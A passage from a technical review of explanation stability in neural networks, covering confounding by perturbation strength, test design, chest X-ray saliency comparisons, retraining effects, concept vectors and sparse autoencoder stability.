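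*Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) proposes a similar warning for chest X-rays. The method rotates each X-ray by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions and adds the four embedding shifts into a risk score. The embeddings come from a separate network, RAD-DINO, so the score measures how RAD-DINO responds to rotation, not what happens inside the network that makes the diagnosis.

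Neither approach tests explanation stability. A relationship between embedding shift and diagnostic error would not show whether explanations change along with representations, because an image can keep its correct diagnosis while its explanation changes, or get a wrong diagnosis with nearly the same explanation, as in the firmware study. A hard-to-read image could also cause both a large embedding shift and a diagnostic error.

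### How perturbation strength creates a correlation

In Wani and colleagues' table, the six perturbations rank in the same order by how often they change answers as by how far they shift embeddings, so the rank correlation is perfect. In Gemma-3-4B, with eight perturbations, it is 0.98. But stronger perturbations may simply increase both. These correlations do not show that, among images given the same perturbation, those whose embeddings move furthest are the ones whose answers change.

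The same thing can happen with explanations. Suppose eight images are tested, four under weak noise and four under strong noise. Each has an explanation score and an embedding score, both of which are cosine similarities between the original and the noisy version:

| Noise | Explanation score | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Weak | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Weak | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Weak | 0.92 | 0.96 |
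| Strong | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Strong | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Strong | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Strong | 0.52 | 0.71 |

Under weak noise, an image with an explanation score of 0.92 is as likely to have the lower embedding score as the higher one, so the correlation between the two scores is zero. It is also zero under strong noise. But across all eight images, with both noise levels combined, the correlation is 0.99.

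The reason is that the covariance of two quantities has two parts. If $E$ is the explanation score, $Z$ the embedding score and $s$ the noise strength, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(E,Z) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(E,Z \mid s)\big]}_{\text{within each strength}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[E\mid s],\,\mathbb{E}[Z\mid s]\big)}_{\text{between strengths}}$$

The covariance within each strength is zero here. The average explanation scores at the two strengths are 0.90 and 0.50, each 0.20 from their overall mean, and the average embedding scores are 0.95 and 0.70, each 0.125 from their overall mean. The covariance between strengths is therefore 0.20 × 0.125 = 0.025. Dividing this by the product of the two standard deviations, 0.201 and 0.125, gives a correlation of 0.99.

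A pooled correlation can even hide a relationship in the opposite direction. If the sample contained only the pairs (0.88, 0.96), (0.92, 0.94), (0.48, 0.71) and (0.52, 0.69), the correlation would be −1 at each strength and 0.98 when pooled.

### Designing a sound test

The simplest remedy is to calculate the correlation separately for each kind and strength of perturbation. To pool the conditions, one can subtract from each score its average within that condition, then correlate the differences. In the eight-image example, this gives a correlation of zero.

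The same setting can still change some images more than others. Independent Gaussian noise changes all images by nearly the same amount, because its total length over 150,528 pixel values typically varies by only about 0.2%. Blur, compression and rotation change a finely detailed image more than a plain one. The researcher should therefore measure how much each image's pixels changed and check whether the correlation remains among images with similar changes.

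Prediction-invariance filtering is necessary, and both explanations must refer to the same class, but filtering tends to remove the images with the largest embedding shifts. The narrower range of shifts usually lowers the correlation between embedding shift and explanation change. A study should report how many images remain and record changes in confidence, which can be observed without access to hidden layers. Embedding shift is only worth using as a warning if it predicts changes in the explanation map better than confidence does. However, confidence is calculated from the embedding, so controlling for it may also remove part of a real link.

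The measures of explanation change and representation change must not use the same quantities. The firmware study's latent explanation would correlate with the concepts in almost any network of that design. Grad-CAM uses one layer's feature maps, so if the embedding comes from the same layer, any correlation is partly due to the formula. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients are a harder test. LIME and other methods that use random samples also need a baseline from repeated runs.

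The researcher should choose the layers before seeing the results, since reporting only the best of many layers would exaggerate the link. The embeddings need centring and a baseline from unrelated images, for the reasons given in an earlier section, and the researcher should report the distance they moved as well as the cosine. If the explanations show locations, the embedding should also keep activations from different positions separate.

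Testing 50 noisy copies of each of 100 images gives 5,000 pairs of scores, but pairs from the same image are not independent. Averaging them leaves one pair per image. About 200 images then give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 at the usual 5% level. The embedding scores could come from half of each image's copies and the explanation scores from the other half. A correlation that remains after this split reflects consistent differences between images rather than chance features of particular noise patterns.

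A shuffling test can reveal any remaining effect of strength. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the embedding scores among images that had the same perturbation, recalculating the correlation each time. In the eight-image example, the pooled correlation is always above 0.98, so the original 0.99 is unremarkable.

Even a correlation that passes these checks would not show that the embedding shift caused the map to change. For the plain gradient, a more direct test is to compare the original map $J^\top g$ with a hybrid map $J^\top g'$, which combines the encoder's Jacobian at the original image with the readout gradient at the perturbed embedding. The difference between the two is the readout part of the change, which passes through the embedding. If this difference is small while the full map changes a lot, embedding shift is not the direct cause of the instability at that layer.

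The test should be run separately on each of several trained networks. Pooling images from different networks would confound the results much as perturbation strength does, because a network with stable embeddings and stable maps would contribute high scores for both, even if the two were unrelated within that network.

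## Is explanation stability a property of the network or of the explanation method?

Embedding shift does not depend on the explanation method, so if two methods rank the stability of the same networks differently, it cannot match both rankings. The hypothesis that networks with more robust representations have more stable explanations therefore requires stability rankings to be similar across methods.

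Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that the rankings change with the explanation method. Their position paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, holds that tests with a single method cannot justify a claim of general stability. They compare such a claim to reporting statistical significance without naming the test.

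### The chest X-ray experiment

Elangovan and Ting trained three convolutional networks, already pretrained on ImageNet, to sort chest X-rays into five classes. For the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), they trained only the final layer. For the next ten, they fine-tuned the hidden layers as well. They then compared each X-ray's map at epoch 8 with its map at epoch 19. Because the X-rays did not change, the experiment measures stability under fine-tuning, not under input perturbation.

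They applied two relatives of Grad-CAM to a late convolutional layer. Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map adaptive weights based on higher-order derivatives. LayerCAM weights every position in every feature map by the gradient at that position.

Each pair of heatmaps was compared in two ways. The first was the Jaccard overlap of the areas above 0.2, after both maps were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second was the Pearson correlation between the full maps. The comparison included only the 2,430 of 3,354 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs. The averages give rarer diseases more weight.

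| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

The network with the most stable maps, measured by overlap, is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. All three networks separated the classes almost perfectly after fine-tuning, so differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain the differences in stability.

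### How much of the ranking reverses?

ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap under both methods, so only the top two networks swap places. The results for each class make even this swap look fragile:

| Class | Weight in average | LayerCAM: DenseNet201 | LayerCAM: InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++: DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++: InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.235 | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
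| Pneumonia | 0.087 | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.528 | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
| COVID-19 | 0.089 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.062 | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |

The same network leads under both methods in four of the five classes, with pneumonia the only exception. InceptionV3's overall lead under LayerCAM comes from tuberculosis, which makes up 4% of the test images but more than half of the weighted average. Without that class, DenseNet201 would lead slightly. When every image counts equally, InceptionV3's lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, an effect that Elangovan and Ting classify as negligible.

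The method still affects how stable a network looks. On COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap falls from 0.720 to 0.404 when Grad-CAM++ replaces LayerCAM, while DenseNet201's barely moves. But Elangovan and Ting report no repeated training runs, and their significance tests account only for variation between images. Retraining the same three networks might change how they rank on stability.

The choice of measure changes the ranking more than the choice of method does. Under both methods, correlation ranks ResNet50V2 first and puts the three networks in the opposite order to overlap. One possible reason is that overlap depends on how much of the image the maps cover. Two unrelated areas that each covered 87% of the image would overlap by about 0.77 on average, which is close to InceptionV3's score under LayerCAM. Overlap also drops when a map spreads out. If the highlighted area doubles,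 overlap cannot exceed 0.5, even if the brightest places stay the same. By the paper's entropy formula, ResNet50V2's Grad-CAM++ maps spread out considerably during fine-tuning.

### Objections to the position

Elangovan and Ting argue against relying on a single method chosen to suit the network and the task. They point out that researchers have no agreed way to match methods to networks, and that InceptionV3 looks stable under one method and much less so under another.

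Elangovan and Ting argue that a map that moves after an update undermines clinicians' trust even if the diagnosis is still correct. They add that the instability reflects a reorganisation of the network's internal representations. This is plausible, since fine-tuning changed the hidden layers, but they did not compare any embeddings. Their experiment therefore cannot settle the paper's opening question of whether a changed map reflects a changed representation or comes from the explanation method.

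Another objection is that explanation methods measure different things, so disagreement between them is normal and informative. Elangovan and Ting partly agree, and argue that a result from one method therefore cannot support a general claim. This concession narrows their position, because a statement such as "This network's LayerCAM maps changed little during fine-tuning" is still about the network if it names the method.

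They recommend that researchers report stability under at least two methods and that regulators require makers of medical devices to specify which methods they use. They also propose scoring each network by its average stability across methods minus the variance between methods. With the weighted overlaps, InceptionV3, the network they warn about, scores higher than DenseNet201 (0.705 against 0.694). The paper's appendix instead gives 0.675 for InceptionV3 and 0.736 for DenseNet201, apparently from unweighted averages. The variances are at most 0.005, too small to affect the score much.

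### Stability across training runs

A network's explanations can stay the same under every input perturbation but change after retraining. For example, a linear model with two features has the same gradient at every input, so perturbing the input cannot change a gradient explanation. But if the two features always had equal values in the training data, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit that data equally well, and retraining could move all the credit from the first feature to the second.

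Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, measured how explanations vary between training runs. They split each dataset into five parts and trained five networks, leaving out a different part each time. For each image, they compared the explanation from the network that had not seen it during training with the explanations from the other four. The distance $\delta$ between two explanations was one minus the absolute value of Spearman's rank correlation. Their first measure, mean generalisability (MeGe), uses the set $S^{=}$ of distances for which both networks were right:

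$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{|S^{=}|}\sum_{\delta \in S^{=}} \delta\Big)^{-1}$$

MeGe is 1 if the explanations always rank the pixels identically. It is also 1 if they always rank the pixels in reverse, because of the absolute value. The distance can never exceed 1, so MeGe should not fall below 0.5, but Fel and colleagues report 0.40 for the plain gradient on ImageNet. Their calculation must have differed from the description, so comparing the scores is safer than relying on their exact values.

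Relative consistency (ReCo) checks whether explanations differ more when predictions differ. It compares the distances in $S^{=}$ with the distances for which only one of the two networks was right, and looks for the threshold that best separates the two groups. The score is the share of distances up to the threshold that belong to $S^{=}$, plus the share of larger distances that do not, minus 1. A method that gave the same map for every image would therefore not get a high ReCo score.

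On CIFAR-10, Fel and colleagues compared ordinary ResNet-18 networks with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. The 1-Lipschitz networks had similar accuracy but higher ReCo scores under six of seven explanation methods. The score rose from 0.15 to 0.81 for the plain gradient but fell from 0.49 to 0.24 for Grad-CAM++. MeGe scores also improved for every method except Grad-CAM++.

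This agreement between methods is evidence that networks differ in how stable their explanations are across training runs. Developers usually build 1-Lipschitz networks by applying the limit to every layer, which prevents any embedding from moving further than the input. The networks with more stable explanations may therefore also have had more robust representations, but the study did not measure that robustness. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the two measures again and recommends them for choosing a method for a given network and for finding networks with better explanations. The exception for Grad-CAM++ shows why a search for better networks needs more than one explanation method.

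### Curvature, weight decay and shifted data

Organisations often retrain a network because their data have changed. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, give the example of a loan applicant who learns that a low salary was the main reason for a rejection. If the applicant earns more but an updated network relies mainly on credit scores, the advice no longer helps. (Meyer and colleagues call this kind of resistance to change "stability" and use "robustness" for resistance to input perturbations.)

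They derive a limit on how far fine-tuning can change the gradient. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the network's weights before and after fine-tuning, and let $d$ be the distance between the old and new data, found by pairing their records as closely as possible. Training includes weight decay, a penalty of strength $\gamma$ on the squared weights. If $L$ is the original network's Lipschitz constant and $C$ a small constant, then

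$$\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\| \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d}{\gamma}} + C$$

The average change in the gradient is at most $\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\|$ times a factor that measures how strongly the gradient responds to the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function limit this factor. Quadrupling the weight decay halves the square-root term, and softplus with a low $\beta$ reduces the curvature. The derivation assumes that training always finds a unique best set of weights, which is not generally true of deep networks.

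Experiments on three tabular datasets supported these predictions. In one, Meyer and colleagues trained small networks on health and economic data from before 2012, then retrained them on the full dataset. The average change in the gradient was 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with a decay of 0.001 and 0.003 with a decay of 0.01. Part of this drop may have occurred only because stronger decay shrank the gradients. But stronger decay also preserved more of the top-ranked features, a measure that does not depend on gradient size. At a decay of 0.001, replacing ReLU with softplus ($\beta = 5$) reduced the change from 0.150 to 0.076. Lower curvature and stronger weight decay made explanations more stable under all four explanation methods tested.

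Stability also depended on the explanation method. For the same networks on a set of loan applications, the share of the top five features that stayed in the top five with the same sign was 0.55 for the plain gradient, 0.66 for LIME, 0.70 for SHAP and 0.94 for SmoothGrad. The ranking of methods changed with the measure. LIME kept a larger share of the top three features than the plain gradient did (0.63 against 0.51), but all the top features kept their sign in only 45% of cases for LIME, compared with 88% for the plain gradient.

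Meyer and colleagues started each retraining from the same random weights as the original training, so their results do not show how stable explanations are when the starting weights change. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* varied the starting weights, but only in the last few layers. It froze the hidden layers of several pretrained networks and trained ten small readouts on each network to predict how authentic people would find an image. It also removed unhelpful feature maps separately for each readout.

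The Grad-CAM maps were typically consistent across the ten readouts, though less so for some architectures. All ten received the same hidden representation, so the remaining differences came from the readouts and the choice of feature maps. Maps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even when the predictions were about equally accurate.

### Concept vectors

Some explanations describe directions in a hidden layer instead of input features. Refitting such an explanation can change it even if the network and its inputs stay the same.

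TCAV, a widely used example, tests whether a concept such as "stripes" influences a class such as "zebra". A researcher collects striped images and a random set of other images, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets' embeddings apart. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped images. For each zebra image $x$, the concept's influence is $g(x) \cdot v$, where $g(x)$ is the readout gradient. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this product is positive.

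A different set of random images gives a different concept vector. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the vector's variance falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Experiments on images, text, tables and combined data supported this result. But the variance of the TCAV score may not fall at all as $N$ grows, a problem that *α-TCAV* (2026) also points out.

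In the last hidden layer, the readout gradient $g$ is the same for every image, so its product with the concept vector, $g \cdot v$, is positive for all zebra images or for none, and the TCAV score is either 1 or 0. If the true product is zero, random variation in $v$ determines the sign of the estimate. The score is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, with a variance of 1/4, however many random images the researcher uses. But averaging the scores from $s$ separate random sets divides the variance by $s$.

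Stability also depends on the form of the concept vector. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) refitted concept vectors 15 times on fixed networks. In an early layer of the object detector YOLOv5, the average cosine similarity between refits was 0.346 for vectors that used every channel at every position. It rose to 0.977 when they first averaged each channel over all positions. The larger vectors have many more parameters to estimate from only 80 training images per concept.

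Mikriukov and colleagues multiply this cosine by the classifier's F1 score, which measures how well it recognises the concept, because a vector can be consistent without being useful. In the last ResNet50 layer they tested, averaging over channels gave a cosine of 0.976 but an F1 score of only 0.423, while averaging over positions gave a cosine of 0.869 and an F1 score of 0.960.

### Sparse autoencoders

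Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of directions in a hidden layer without labelled examples of a concept, and approximate each embedding as a weighted sum of a few of those directions. Two autoencoders that start from different random values often learn quite different dictionaries from the same embeddings. Archetypal sparse autoencoders, introduced in 2025, require each direction to be a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually the centres of clusters in the data. Their developers reported more stable dictionaries and attributed the improvement to this constraint.

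Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the reported stability to how the dictionaries were initialized. Every archetypal run began with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so the distance between two runs was zero before training. The ordinary autoencoders in the comparison began with different random dictionaries. To separate the effect of initialization from that of the archetypal method, Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary autoencoders the same cluster centres. The table shows the average cosine distance between matched directions from two runs, using embeddings from the image network DINOv2 and the language model Pythia-160m.

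| Autoencoder | Starting dictionary | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary | Cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.112 |

With the same start, the ordinary autoencoder was more stable than the archetypal one, so the archetypal constraint was not the source of the stability. In a separate test on Pythia-160m, both autoencoders started from random dictionaries. After training on 50 million tokens, the distance between runs was about 0.17 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.35 for the archetypal one. Brzozowski and Chung use "stabilisation" only for runs that start with different dictionaries and become more similar during training, and argue that only this convergence is evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

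They also found that cosine similarity overstated how similar the dictionaries were. Before centring, the average cosine between different cluster centres was 0.362 for Pythia-160m and 0.298 for DINOv2. Centring reduced both to about zero. The original paper describes standardising the embeddings, which would have removed this effect, but its public code omits this step.

The evidence about the starting point is stronger than the evidence about the measure, because the distances in the table come from centred embeddings and the archetypal autoencoder still appeared more stable than the randomly started one. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of one small language model, and they did not try other training settings.

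### When would stability belong to the network?

A network could reasonably be called more stable than another if its explanations ranked as more stable under different explanation methods, measures and perturbations. The methods would only have to rank the networks in the same order, even if their maps differed. They should also differ in approach, as plain gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME do, because two methods that use the same feature maps may agree for that reason alone. Methods that hardly depend on the network's weights should not count.

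In the chest X-ray averages, the network accounts for 82% of the variation among the six overlap scores, the method for 13% and particular combinations of network and method for 5%. With correlation as the measure, the network's share is 55%, still the largest. The networks differed mainly because ResNet50V2 stood apart from the other two. But it is the least stable network by overlap and the most stable by correlation, so these results do not justify calling any of the three stable in general.

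A larger test should train each architecture several times from different random weights. If two runs of the same architecture differ as much as two different architectures do, the ranking describes individual trained networks rather than architectures. Stability should also be ranked separately for input perturbations and retraining, since the linear model with two equal features is perfectly stable when its inputs are perturbed but can be completely unstable when it is retrained.

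Meyer and colleagues' networks with low curvature and strong weight decay come closest to meeting this standard, because their advantage held for four explanation methods and several measures. That advantage applies to retraining from the same starting weights on shifted tabular data, and nobody has shown that these networks would also rank highest under input perturbations.
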